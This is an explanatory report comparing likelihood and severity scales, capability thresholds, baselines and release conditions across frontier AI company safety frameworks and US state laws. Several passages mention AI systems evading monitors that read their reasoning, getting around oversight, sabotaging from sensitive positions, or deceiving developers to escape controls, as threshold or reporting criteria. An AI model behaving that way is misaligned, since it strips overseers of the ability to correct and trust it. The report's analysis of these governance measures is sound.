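# Comparing likelihood and severity scales in frontier AI safety frameworks and regulations

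## What likelihood and severity scales are and which documents set them

Companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models) rate the dangers of those models by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, as do the legislators and standards bodies that regulate or advise them. They sort likelihood and severity into levels, such as low, medium and high, or set a threshold above which a harm counts as severe or catastrophic. A likelihood or severity scale is a set of such levels with their definitions. The definitions differ between documents, so anyone who compares ratings without checking them can easily misjudge which of two risks is greater.

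A single company can set different severity thresholds in different documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on May 28, explains how the company's practices fit new AI laws. The harms it covers include any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which remains the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 300 people and cost $5 billion would exceed both thresholds in the newer document but neither in the older one.

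OpenAI notes in the newer document that the older one may define catastrophic risk differently. In the older document, it explains that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Someone who hears that a model poses "no risk of severe harm" therefore needs to know which document the phrase comes from. If "thousands" means at least two thousand and "hundreds" at least two hundred, the two thresholds differ by a factor of at least 40 in people and 200 in dollars, so no single multiplier converts one into the other.

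### Risk as likelihood and severity

In safety engineering, risk combines likelihood and severity, a usage that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) traces to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, measured in deaths, injuries or money, or described in words. A document's severity cut-off is the smallest harm it counts as severe or catastrophic, such as OpenAI's 50 deaths.

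Likelihood is the probability of the harm per unit, such as per attempt, per model or per year. A number without that unit is close to meaningless. If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success and attackers make 200 independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one success in that year is about 87%.

Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, added up over all the ways a harm could occur. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for each route of attack by multiplying the attempts expected per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from one success. With 1,000 attempts, a 2% success rate and $500,000 lost per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

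Expected harm is convenient because it puts different risks into one unit, but it loses information about how likely and how severe each one is. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people gives ten expected deaths a year. So do ten separate accidents that are certain to happen every year and kill one person each. Only the attack would meet a severity cut-off of 50 deaths per incident.

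### Ranked levels and numbers

On a numerical scale, the levels are quantities, such as a 3% chance per year or 50 deaths. On an ordinal scale, levels such as low, medium and high are ranked, but the distances between them are undefined. Some scales combine the two by attaching a range of numbers to each named level.

Suppose two companies both rate the yearly likelihood that a model contributes to a catastrophe as low, medium or high. Company A starts "high" at 10% and company B starts it at 1%. If the likelihood is 8% for A's model and 2% for B's, A reports "medium" and B reports "high", even though B's model is safer.

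Real labels can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In 2025, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no part in its decisions. "High" is therefore the lowest level in the framework, though it would be the highest on a scale of low, medium and high.

Ordinal levels also cannot be meaningfully multiplied, although people often do this, usually by numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 and multiplying the likelihood number by the severity number. The table shows three invented risks with known true values.

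| Risk | Likelihood per year | Severity | Score if levels are 1, 2, 3 | Score if levels are 1, 2, 5 | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pathogen | Low (1 in 1,000) | High (10,000 deaths) | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Attack on a hospital network | Medium (1 in 100) | Medium (50 deaths) | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Sabotaged factory controller | High (1 in 10) | Low (1 death) | 3 | 5 | 0.1 |

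The hospital attack looks like the worst of the three scenarios if the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, but the mildest if they are numbered 1, 2 and 5. Both numberings keep the levels in the same order, and order is all an ordinal scale contains, so the scale gives no basis for choosing between them. Under either numbering, the pathogen and the factory controller tie, even though their expected deaths differ by a factor of 100.

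A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Its designer chooses a rating for each cell instead of multiplying likelihood by severity. This is legitimate with ordinal levels, but the ratings depend on the designer's judgment and have no meaning outside that grid.

### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and risk tiers

Many of the lines drawn in company policies are capability thresholds, which are things a model can do that trigger safeguards. They are stated without a probability of harm and belong to neither a likelihood scale nor a severity scale. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI explains that the model, if suitably equipped, can discover previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, in many well-defended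 systems and without step-by-step human guidance. This describes what the model can do, but not how often anyone would use it to do damage or how much damage they would do. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. A hypothetical example is "no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of contributing to an incident with over 1,000 deaths". A severity cut-off is only part of such a limit. OpenAI's "thousands of people" specifies which harms count, but not how likely such a harm may become before the company withholds a model.

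*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two ways a company can use a risk threshold. It can apply the threshold directly by estimating an AI model's risk, adding safeguards if the estimate is too high, and estimating again. Or it can use the risk threshold to set a capability threshold. To do this, the company models how harm would occur, finds the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and makes that capability the trigger for safeguards that would bring the risk back down. A reader could in principle recover the likelihood and severity behind a capability threshold set this way.

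According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frontier AI safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. For example, Google DeepMind defines its "Critical Capability Levels" as levels at which models without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes that definition, gave the company 10% for prioritizing severe and probable risks. It criticized the company for expressing a preference for the most likely severe risks without setting out the scenarios it considered or why it ranked some above others.

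Risk tiers are the levels into which a document sorts models or risks, though despite the name they can describe a model's capabilities rather than its risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control, and it describes nearly all of them by what the model can do. Its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the High capability threshold from the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The same capability therefore appears in two documents whose severity cut-offs differ by a factor of at least 40.

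The type of threshold also matters when two companies' thresholds seem to agree. Anterola and colleagues judge that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe roughly the same harm. But Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm at severe scale, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model can meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

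### Compared with what, and released to whom

A statement of risk also depends on its baseline, the world without the model to which added risk is compared. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm relative to that baseline. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares what a novice could do with the model to what the same novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For a model's ability to speed up AI research, OpenAI's High threshold uses a 2024 baseline.

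Other developers assess a new model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what other available models and tools already create. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack was 2% with the tools of 2021, is 5% with the models now available, and will be 6% once a new model comes out. The added risk is four percentage points relative to 2021, but the marginal risk is only one point. Both figures are correct, and a company that wants to sound reassuring will prefer the marginal figure. Each release in a series can add a single point while the total keeps climbing, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares to the boiling frog.

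Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. A model can rate High for capability and low for residual risk because the first rating describes it before safeguards and the second describes it after them. OpenAI bases deployment on residual risk and holds a model back if that risk exceeds acceptable levels, until further safeguards reduce it. Its framework does not define "acceptable" with a number.

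Finally, a risk depends on the release condition, meaning who can use the model and how: internal use, vetted customers, public access, or downloadable weights (the files that let anyone run and alter the model). Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, which they set to 1 for public access through the company's servers. The multiplier is below 1 for restricted access and can be above 1 for downloadable weights, since users can remove the safety training. If public access meant $100 million of expected harm a year, a multiplier of 0.2 for vetted customers would reduce that to $20 million. Anterola and colleagues describe the evidence for these multipliers as the weakest part of their cyber model.

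### Company policies, laws and guidance

These scales appear in three kinds of document. Companies write safety policies that bind only themselves. Legislators write laws, such as California's SB 53, whose threshold of 50 people or $1 billion explains the low figures in OpenAI's newer document. Standards bodies and government institutes write voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

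Most of the company policies exist because of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), though a few companies, including OpenAI, already had one. Sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the commitments on May 21, 2024, the day the British and South Korean governments opened the summit. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to develop and deploy models only if residual risk would stay below those thresholds. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. By February 2025 the UK government had added more organizations to the list.

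Under the Seoul commitments, a company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors. It has to explain how it chose them, and there should be some way to assess whether a model has crossed one, but the text sets no common unit, such as a number of deaths, a sum of money or a probability. That flexibility probably helped to get 16 signatures, but it also let companies meet the commitments with thresholds that could not be compared. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said in the UK government's press release: "Thresholds need to be interoperable." At the close of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

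*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares twelve of the policies that companies have published. By METR's count, which Anterola and colleagues cite, nine include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development.

### Who compares ratings, and in what order

Regulators need to compare these documents because they receive them from several companies under one law. Auditors must determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, but companies often define thresholds by internal tests that outsiders cannot run, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardized external audits exist. A board that oversees release decisions, as a committee of OpenAI's board does, may receive two severity cut-offs from its own staff. Customers choosing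 between models see similar-looking labels.

Anterola and colleagues argue that incomparable thresholds also create a competitive problem, because a company can loosen its own thresholds and still claim to match its rivals' commitments, which puts pressure on the rivals to loosen theirs.

Comparing two ratings is a matter of six steps, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Find the scale. Locate the definitions in each document, often in a footnote or an appendix, and note the baseline, the release condition and whether the rating applies before or after safeguards.
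2. Convert severity. Put both cut-offs into the same unit, such as deaths per incident, and record what the conversion leaves out.
3. Convert likelihood. Put both statements on the same "per", or establish that one document contains no likelihood at all.
4. Combine the two, as expected harm where there are numbers and in a matrix where there are only ranks.
5. Check for manipulation, by asking whether another reasonable choice of scale, baseline or cut-off would have produced a higher rating.
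6. Compare the results, and only those parts of them that survived the conversions.

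## Finding the scale in a company's safety policy

Companies rarely put a whole scale in one place. The names of the levels usually stand in a table, the definition of severe harm in a footnote, and the rules about who may use the model in a chapter on safeguards. Six questions are enough to collect the pieces:

1. What is the severity cut-off? Look for the definition of "severe" or "catastrophic", and then for any figure that applies to one threshold only.
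2. Is the trigger a capability or a harm? "The model can do X" is a capability. "The model adds expected harm" is a harm.
3. Is there any likelihood? Search for "likely", "odds", "plausible" and "expected", and note whether a number and a unit come with the word.
4. What is the baseline? It usually follows "relative to", "additional" or "counterfactual".
5. Who is the actor? It could be a novice, an expert, a state-backed team, an employee or the model itself.
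6. What is the release condition? Note whether the safeguards apply to public access, internal use or development, and what the company does about theft of the weights.

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows how scattered the answers can be. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. That sentence contains the trigger (a capability), the baseline and the actor. The severity cut-off is in a footnote on the first page. The release condition is two columns to the right of the threshold, where OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. The only reference to likelihood is in the column between them, where OpenAI describes the associated risk as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks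 by non-state actors but gives no figure.

When the policy gives no answer, the right entry is "none stated". Filling the gap with a number from the company's other document or from a law would make the result partly the reader's own scale. The version and date belong in the notes too, because companies revise these texts often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July.

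### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. The policy describes its severity cut-off in words and gives no number. In a footnote, Anthropic applies "catastrophic risk" to the most serious harms that advanced AI could cause, such as threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems." It uses the term "in its plain meaning" and adopts no statutory definition. Anthropic addresses laws with specific thresholds, such as California's SB 53, in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

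Anthropic therefore has two documents that use "catastrophic" in different senses, much as OpenAI has two severity cut-offs. An attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold of 50 but would hardly destabilize global systems. Only one of Anthropic's two meanings includes a number, whereas both of OpenAI's cut-offs do.

The policy contains four thresholds:

- Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
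- Novel chemical or biological weapons: with the model, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon, work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, so that sabotage could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
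- Automated research and development: models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

The threshold for novel weapons has a more definite severity cut-off than the others. Another footnote limits it to weapons that could cause events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A reader can use the death toll of COVID-19 to estimate the cut-off for novel weapons, but not for non-novel weapons, because Anthropic gives no such comparison for them.

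The weapons thresholds are based on capability, while the threshold for misaligned AI also depends on how people use the model. An unchanged model could cross that threshold if a company gave it extensive access to the company's training systems, so testing the model alone cannot establish whether it has done so. The second route to the research threshold depends on an observed or expected change in the world. Progress must reach double both the rate expected without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without them over at least three model generations. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means improving about 81-fold in a year, or two years' progress in one.

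Anthropic expresses likelihood in its policy as a comparison. For non-novel weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic does not specify the starting probability, the time period or how large an increase counts as "significantly". A rise from one in a million to two in a million per year doubles the likelihood, and so does a rise from 1% to 2%, though the second adds 10,000 times as much risk. It is unclear whether both rises would count as "significantly more likely" or only the second. The wording for misaligned AI, "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", omits the same details.

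Actual estimates are to be found in the Risk Reports, which Anthropic has committed to publishing every three to six months. In them, it assesses the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic (2026) describes these reports on its policy updates page as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. But the policy doesn't specify how large a risk would have to be to stop a release.

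For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic offers a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline, not as a fixed rule. It gives no baseline year for non-novel weapons. Anthropic considers marginal risk later, when it decides whether to proceed. If it judges that the absolute risk from AI systems across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because other developers' systems pose the risk anyway, it must add an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight trust, must approve the Risk Report.

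The release condition covers harm through Anthropic's products and through stolen weights. Internal use matters for misaligned AI and automated research. At the automated research threshold, the actors include Anthropic's employees, up to and including the chief executive.

Anthropic divides its table into plans it expects to carry out regardless of what competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry. The "significantly more likely" standard is among the recommendations, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone, so missing the standard would not break a commitment. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the standard continuously but does not guarantee it.

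### OpenAI

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at High could significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing means, and a model at Critical presents a meaningful risk of a new means of causing such harm "with no ready precedent". The levels therefore differ mostly in whether the means is new. In one place, OpenAI notes that spreading the ability to create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths, but the severity cut-off for both levels is thousands of people.

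OpenAI took much of the wording of the Frontier Governance Framework's tiers from the older document:

| Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | How the wording compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical, High | CBRN, Tier 2 | Almost identical |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | CBRN, Tier 3 | Almost identical |
| Cybersecurity, High | Cyber offense, Tier 2 | Same capabilities, but Tier 2 adds "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
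| Cybersecurity, Critical | Cyber offense, Tier 3 | Almost identical |
| AI self-improvement, High and Critical | Loss of control, Tiers 2 and 3 | Different capabilities |
| No counterpart | Tier 1 in each of the three categories | New |
| No counterpart | Harmful manipulation | No tiers yet |

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for cyberattacks, a reader can treat High as Tier 2 and Critical as Tier 3, though the match is slightly less exact for cyber Tier 2, which adds an actor. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, fits the description of cyber Tier 3.

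The correspondence fails for loss of control. A model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this by a superhuman research agent, or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Tier 2 for loss of control requires expert-level work on long, complex tasks and the ability to reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read the model's written reasoning. A model that sped up research enormously but was poor at evading detection would be High in the older document and below Tier 2 in the newer one.

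The severity cut-offs differ in what they count as well as in size. In the newer document, the deaths or losses must arise from a single incident, and the model must materially contribute to them. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm has no such limit. Suppose a model enabled ten separate attacks that each killed 300 people. Each attack would exceed the newer cut-off by itself. The attacks would meet the older cut-off only if their 3,000 deaths count together, and OpenAI does not specify whether they do. The newer document also introduces its figures with the word "including", so they are examples of "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and smaller incidents could also qualify.

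A report on a model may lack a rating for a risk because the company does not track that risk. OpenAI tracks a category in its Preparedness Framework only if the harm is plausible, severe, measurable through capability tests, not achievable in the same way with pre-AI tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It dropped persuasion in 2025 because the risk did not meet these criteria, and it moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. Both subjects appear in the newer document, where OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor it after release. The lack of a persuasion rating in a model's report results from OpenAI's criteria and is not evidence about the model.

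Neither document contains a probability. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers both when judging residual risk. It does not publish the estimates or the level it would accept. OpenAI has numerical severity cut-offs but does not commit in these texts to publishing a risk estimate. Anthropic promises to publish assessments of absolute risk, but defines its severity cut-off in words.

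In the Preparedness Framework, the actor for biological and chemical weapons is a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) at the High threshold, and an expert or the model itself at Critical. For cyberattacks, no actor is specified at High, and at Critical the model works without human help or from a single high-level goal.

At the High capability level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment and security controls during development. For High cyber capability, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. At Critical, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The 2025 text did not define the Critical standard and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one.

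OpenAI first applied this rule in the summer of 2026, and the case shows that a level can be assigned on weaker or stronger evidence. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then in development. The Frontier Governance Framework had already explained that OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold on that basis, out of caution. By September 1 the company had run more tests, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model meets the threshold. The safeguards are similar in both cases, but an auditor who compares two companies' models should record whether each model was treated as Critical or found to be Critical.

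Development slowed in between but did not stop. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under the company's strictest security rules, while many other workloads waited for an upgrade. On September 3, OpenAI released Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. A model rated "Critical" may therefore still be released, even though the framework's table pairs that rating with a halt. OpenAI also announced in the August post that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so a reader of later ratings should check which edition they refer to.

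OpenAI's baseline can shift as well. Its capability levels have fixed baseline years, but when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, as long as doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's.

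### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) puts no number on "severe" in the main text or the glossary. Its critical capability levels concern severe harm, and this version adds tracked capability levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". Together they form an ordinal severity scale with two levels, each defined only relative to the other.

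Google DeepMind sets tracked levels for CBRN weapons and for "stealth and situational awareness", a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation. It sets none for cyberattacks or manipulation, so a model that made moderately damaging cyberattacks easier would reach no level. "No level reached" therefore covers a wider range of harm for cyberattacks than for CBRN weapons.

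Google DeepMind's triggers for misuse combine capability with harm. A model reaches the critical level for CBRN if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in reference scenarios, to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The levels for cyberattacks and manipulation use the same phrase. Expected harm includes likelihood by definition, so Google DeepMind's thresholds include likelihood, unlike OpenAI's, but Google DeepMind gives no number for likelihood or severity.

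The phrase can also be read in two ways. It may require the expected harm to be severe, or it may require only some additional expected harm from severe events. Suppose "severe" meant 1,000 deaths. A model that added a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack killing 10,000 people would add ten expected deaths a year. That is far below 1,000, so the model would not reach the threshold under the first reading, but it would under the second because the attack is severe. Google DeepMind does not say which it means. The second reading seems more natural, since almost no single model would add a thousand expected deaths a year, but anyone who converts the threshold into numbers should state which reading they chose.

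Google DeepMind's critical levels for AI research work differently. A model reaches the "acceleration" level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than it has been historically. It reaches the "automation" level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Both levels resemble Anthropic's research threshold, but Anthropic specifies a doubling instead of "substantially" and allows a fivefold difference in cost instead of requiring "approximately comparable" costs.

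Like the other two companies, Google DeepMind uses one baseline to define a critical level and another to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its footnote defines "additional" harm from misuse as harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. When deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, however, the company may consider what other publicly available models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the marginal risk from releasing Google's is probably low. A model that reaches a critical level can therefore still qualify for release if comparable models are already available.

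For misuse, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only before external release. For AI research, it also requires them for high-risk internal uses, such as automating research or building security infrastructure, but not for further development. OpenAI, by contrast, requires safeguards during development at its Critical level. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for the weights at each critical level, but may accept less if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It may also skip the full capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the residual risk.

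The company will deem its safeguards adequate if they reduce the increase in likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". It will consider factors including how often people have tried to misuse similar models, how robust the safeguards are and how widely it will release the model. There is no figure for "acceptable", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. As a result, only the company can apply two of the framework's main terms, "severe" and "acceptable".

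### NVIDIA, Cohere, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Six other companies in METR's comparison built their scales differently. The comparison lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, both since replaced, so its entries for these six may also be out of date. The six companies' 2025 policies are useful mainly as examples of the kinds of scale a reader will find, and anyone rating a current model should get the latest edition from the company's site.

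NVIDIA and Cohere came closest to the usual method of safety engineering. NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment defined risk by likelihood, severity and controllability, meaning how well people can detect or control the harm. Two harms of equal likelihood and severity can therefore receive different ratings, so a reader has to separate out controllability before comparing NVIDIA's ratings with those based only on likelihood and severity. Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework considered the likelihood and severity of harms in the settings where its business customers use its models. A harm that is rare in an office may be more common among the general public, so Cohere's ratings do not apply to public use.

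xAI used numerical benchmark cut-offs. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous help that it should refuse. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These cut-offs are easier to check than anything in the three larger frameworks. They are also easy to mistake for likelihoods of harm. An answer rate of 5% is a probability per query in a test, and a determined user can rephrase. If each attempt were independent, 20 attempts would get at least one answer about 64% of the time. How often an answer would then lead to an attack, and how many people the attack would hurt, are separate questions that the benchmark leaves open.

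Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started with catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, then rated a model by how much it would contribute to those scenarios. A model was critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario, high if it would give significant uplift without enabling one, and moderate if it would contribute less than that. These levels therefore rank uplift toward a fixed harm, not the likelihood or severity of the harm. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for which capabilities to track.

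Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which shares its name with OpenAI's newer document, rated capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework had only one threshold for each type of risk, also called critical. At OpenAI, "critical" is the higher of two levels. Comparing any two labels therefore requires knowing how many levels each scale has and what happens at each one.

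### The six answers for the three largest frameworks

OpenAI has two columns in the table because its two documents give different answers.

| Question | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity cut-off | No general number; comparable to COVID-19 or worse for novel weapons | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident | No number; "severe" for critical levels, "significant" for tracked levels |
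| Capability or harm | Capability; also usage for misaligned AI and the pace of progress for research | Capability; also the pace of progress for Critical self-improvement | Capability | Capability defined by added expected harm for misuse; capability or the pace of progress for AI research |
| Likelihood | "Significantly more likely"; no number | "Significantly increased likelihood" in the description of one risk; no number | OpenAI estimates probability but publishes no number | Part of "expected harm"; no number |
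| Baseline | Best models of 2023 for novel weapons; past rate of progress for research; none stated for non-novel weapons | Tools of 2021 for weapons; 2024 for AI research | Tools of 2021 for CBRN Tier 2 | World without generative AI for misuse; historical rates for AI research |
| Actor | People with basic technical training, well-resourced teams, insiders or the model itself | Novices or experts for weapons; none named for High cyber; the model itself for parts of Critical | Novices or experts for CBRN; small organizations for cyber Tier 2; the model itself for loss of control | Low- to medium-resourced actors for CBRN; none named for cyber |
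| Release condition | Product access and theft of weights; internal use for misaligned AI and research | High: before external deployment, and for cyber also large-scale internal use. Critical: during development | Before deployment, with residual risk at acceptable levels; some internal use | Misuse: before external deployment. AI research: also high-risk internal use |

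## Finding the scale in a law

Legislators usually put a law's scale in one defined term, which later duties refer back to. In American laws on frontier AI, that term is "catastrophic risk". Its definition is one long sentence with six parts: the harm counted, the numerical threshold, whether the harm must come from a single incident, the causal link between model and harm, the word for likelihood, and the kinds of conduct that qualify. The exceptions that follow the definition can also contain a baseline.

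### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and has been in force since January 1, 2026. The table breaks the law's definition into parts, using the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Part | Wording or content |
| --- | --- |
| Harm | "death of, or serious injury to" people, or "damage to, or loss of, property" |
| Number | "more than 50 people" or "more than one billion dollars" |
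| Incident | "arising from a single incident" |
| Causal link | "materially contribute to" |
| Likelihood | "foreseeable and material risk" |
| Conduct | The model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; or it commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user |

Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the cut-off of 50. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would exceed it, but one that killed 50 and injured nobody else would not. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value does not count. If a cyberattack destroyed $400 million of equipment and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $400 million would count.

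The legislature did not define "single incident". If a model acting alone stole $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, a court could count the thefts as one incident with a loss of $2 billion or as 100,000 incidents with a loss of $20,000 each.

The statute uses "material" in two senses. In "materially contribute", it means that the model must play more than a trivial role in causing the harm but need not be the only cause. In "foreseeable and material risk", it refers to likelihood, but the statute gives no probability or time period. A company that estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack killing 1,000 people could not tell from the statute whether that risk was "material".

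For cyberattacks, the list of conduct narrows California's definition more than the numbers do. Suppose a criminal group directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, and 200 people died. That is four times the cut-off, but humans oversaw the attack, and expert-level help counts only for CBRN weapons. Unless the model also evaded someone's control, the attack seems to fall outside the definition. A company's cyber threshold can therefore cover attacks that the definition leaves out.

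The law's exceptions set the baseline. A developer need not count information that people can find in substantially similar form in "a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model), so the baseline includes textbooks but not a rival's chatbot. This is stricter than the approach of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which allow themselves comparisons with rival models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

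Summaries of the law can lose these details. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California’s SB 53*, gives the cut-offs as "50 or more people" and "at least $1 billion". The statute requires both the harm and the conduct, but the explainer puts them in the same list, as if expert-level help with a weapon could qualify without the casualties.

SB 53 has a much lower severity cut-off for reporting. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. One death or bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control or from unauthorized access to the model's weights. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The act's whistleblower provisions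 use a slightly different definition, which also includes property damage from stolen weights.

California's law sets the severity cut-off but leaves the capability thresholds to the companies. "Large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, must publish a safety framework. In it, a company must describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Neither the state nor the company has to specify a probability.

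From January 2027, a state department will recommend annual updates to the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. This review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so it will not change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

### New York and Illinois

New York's current definition is almost identical to California's, but many descriptions of the law are out of date. As first passed in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered harm to at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according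 to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

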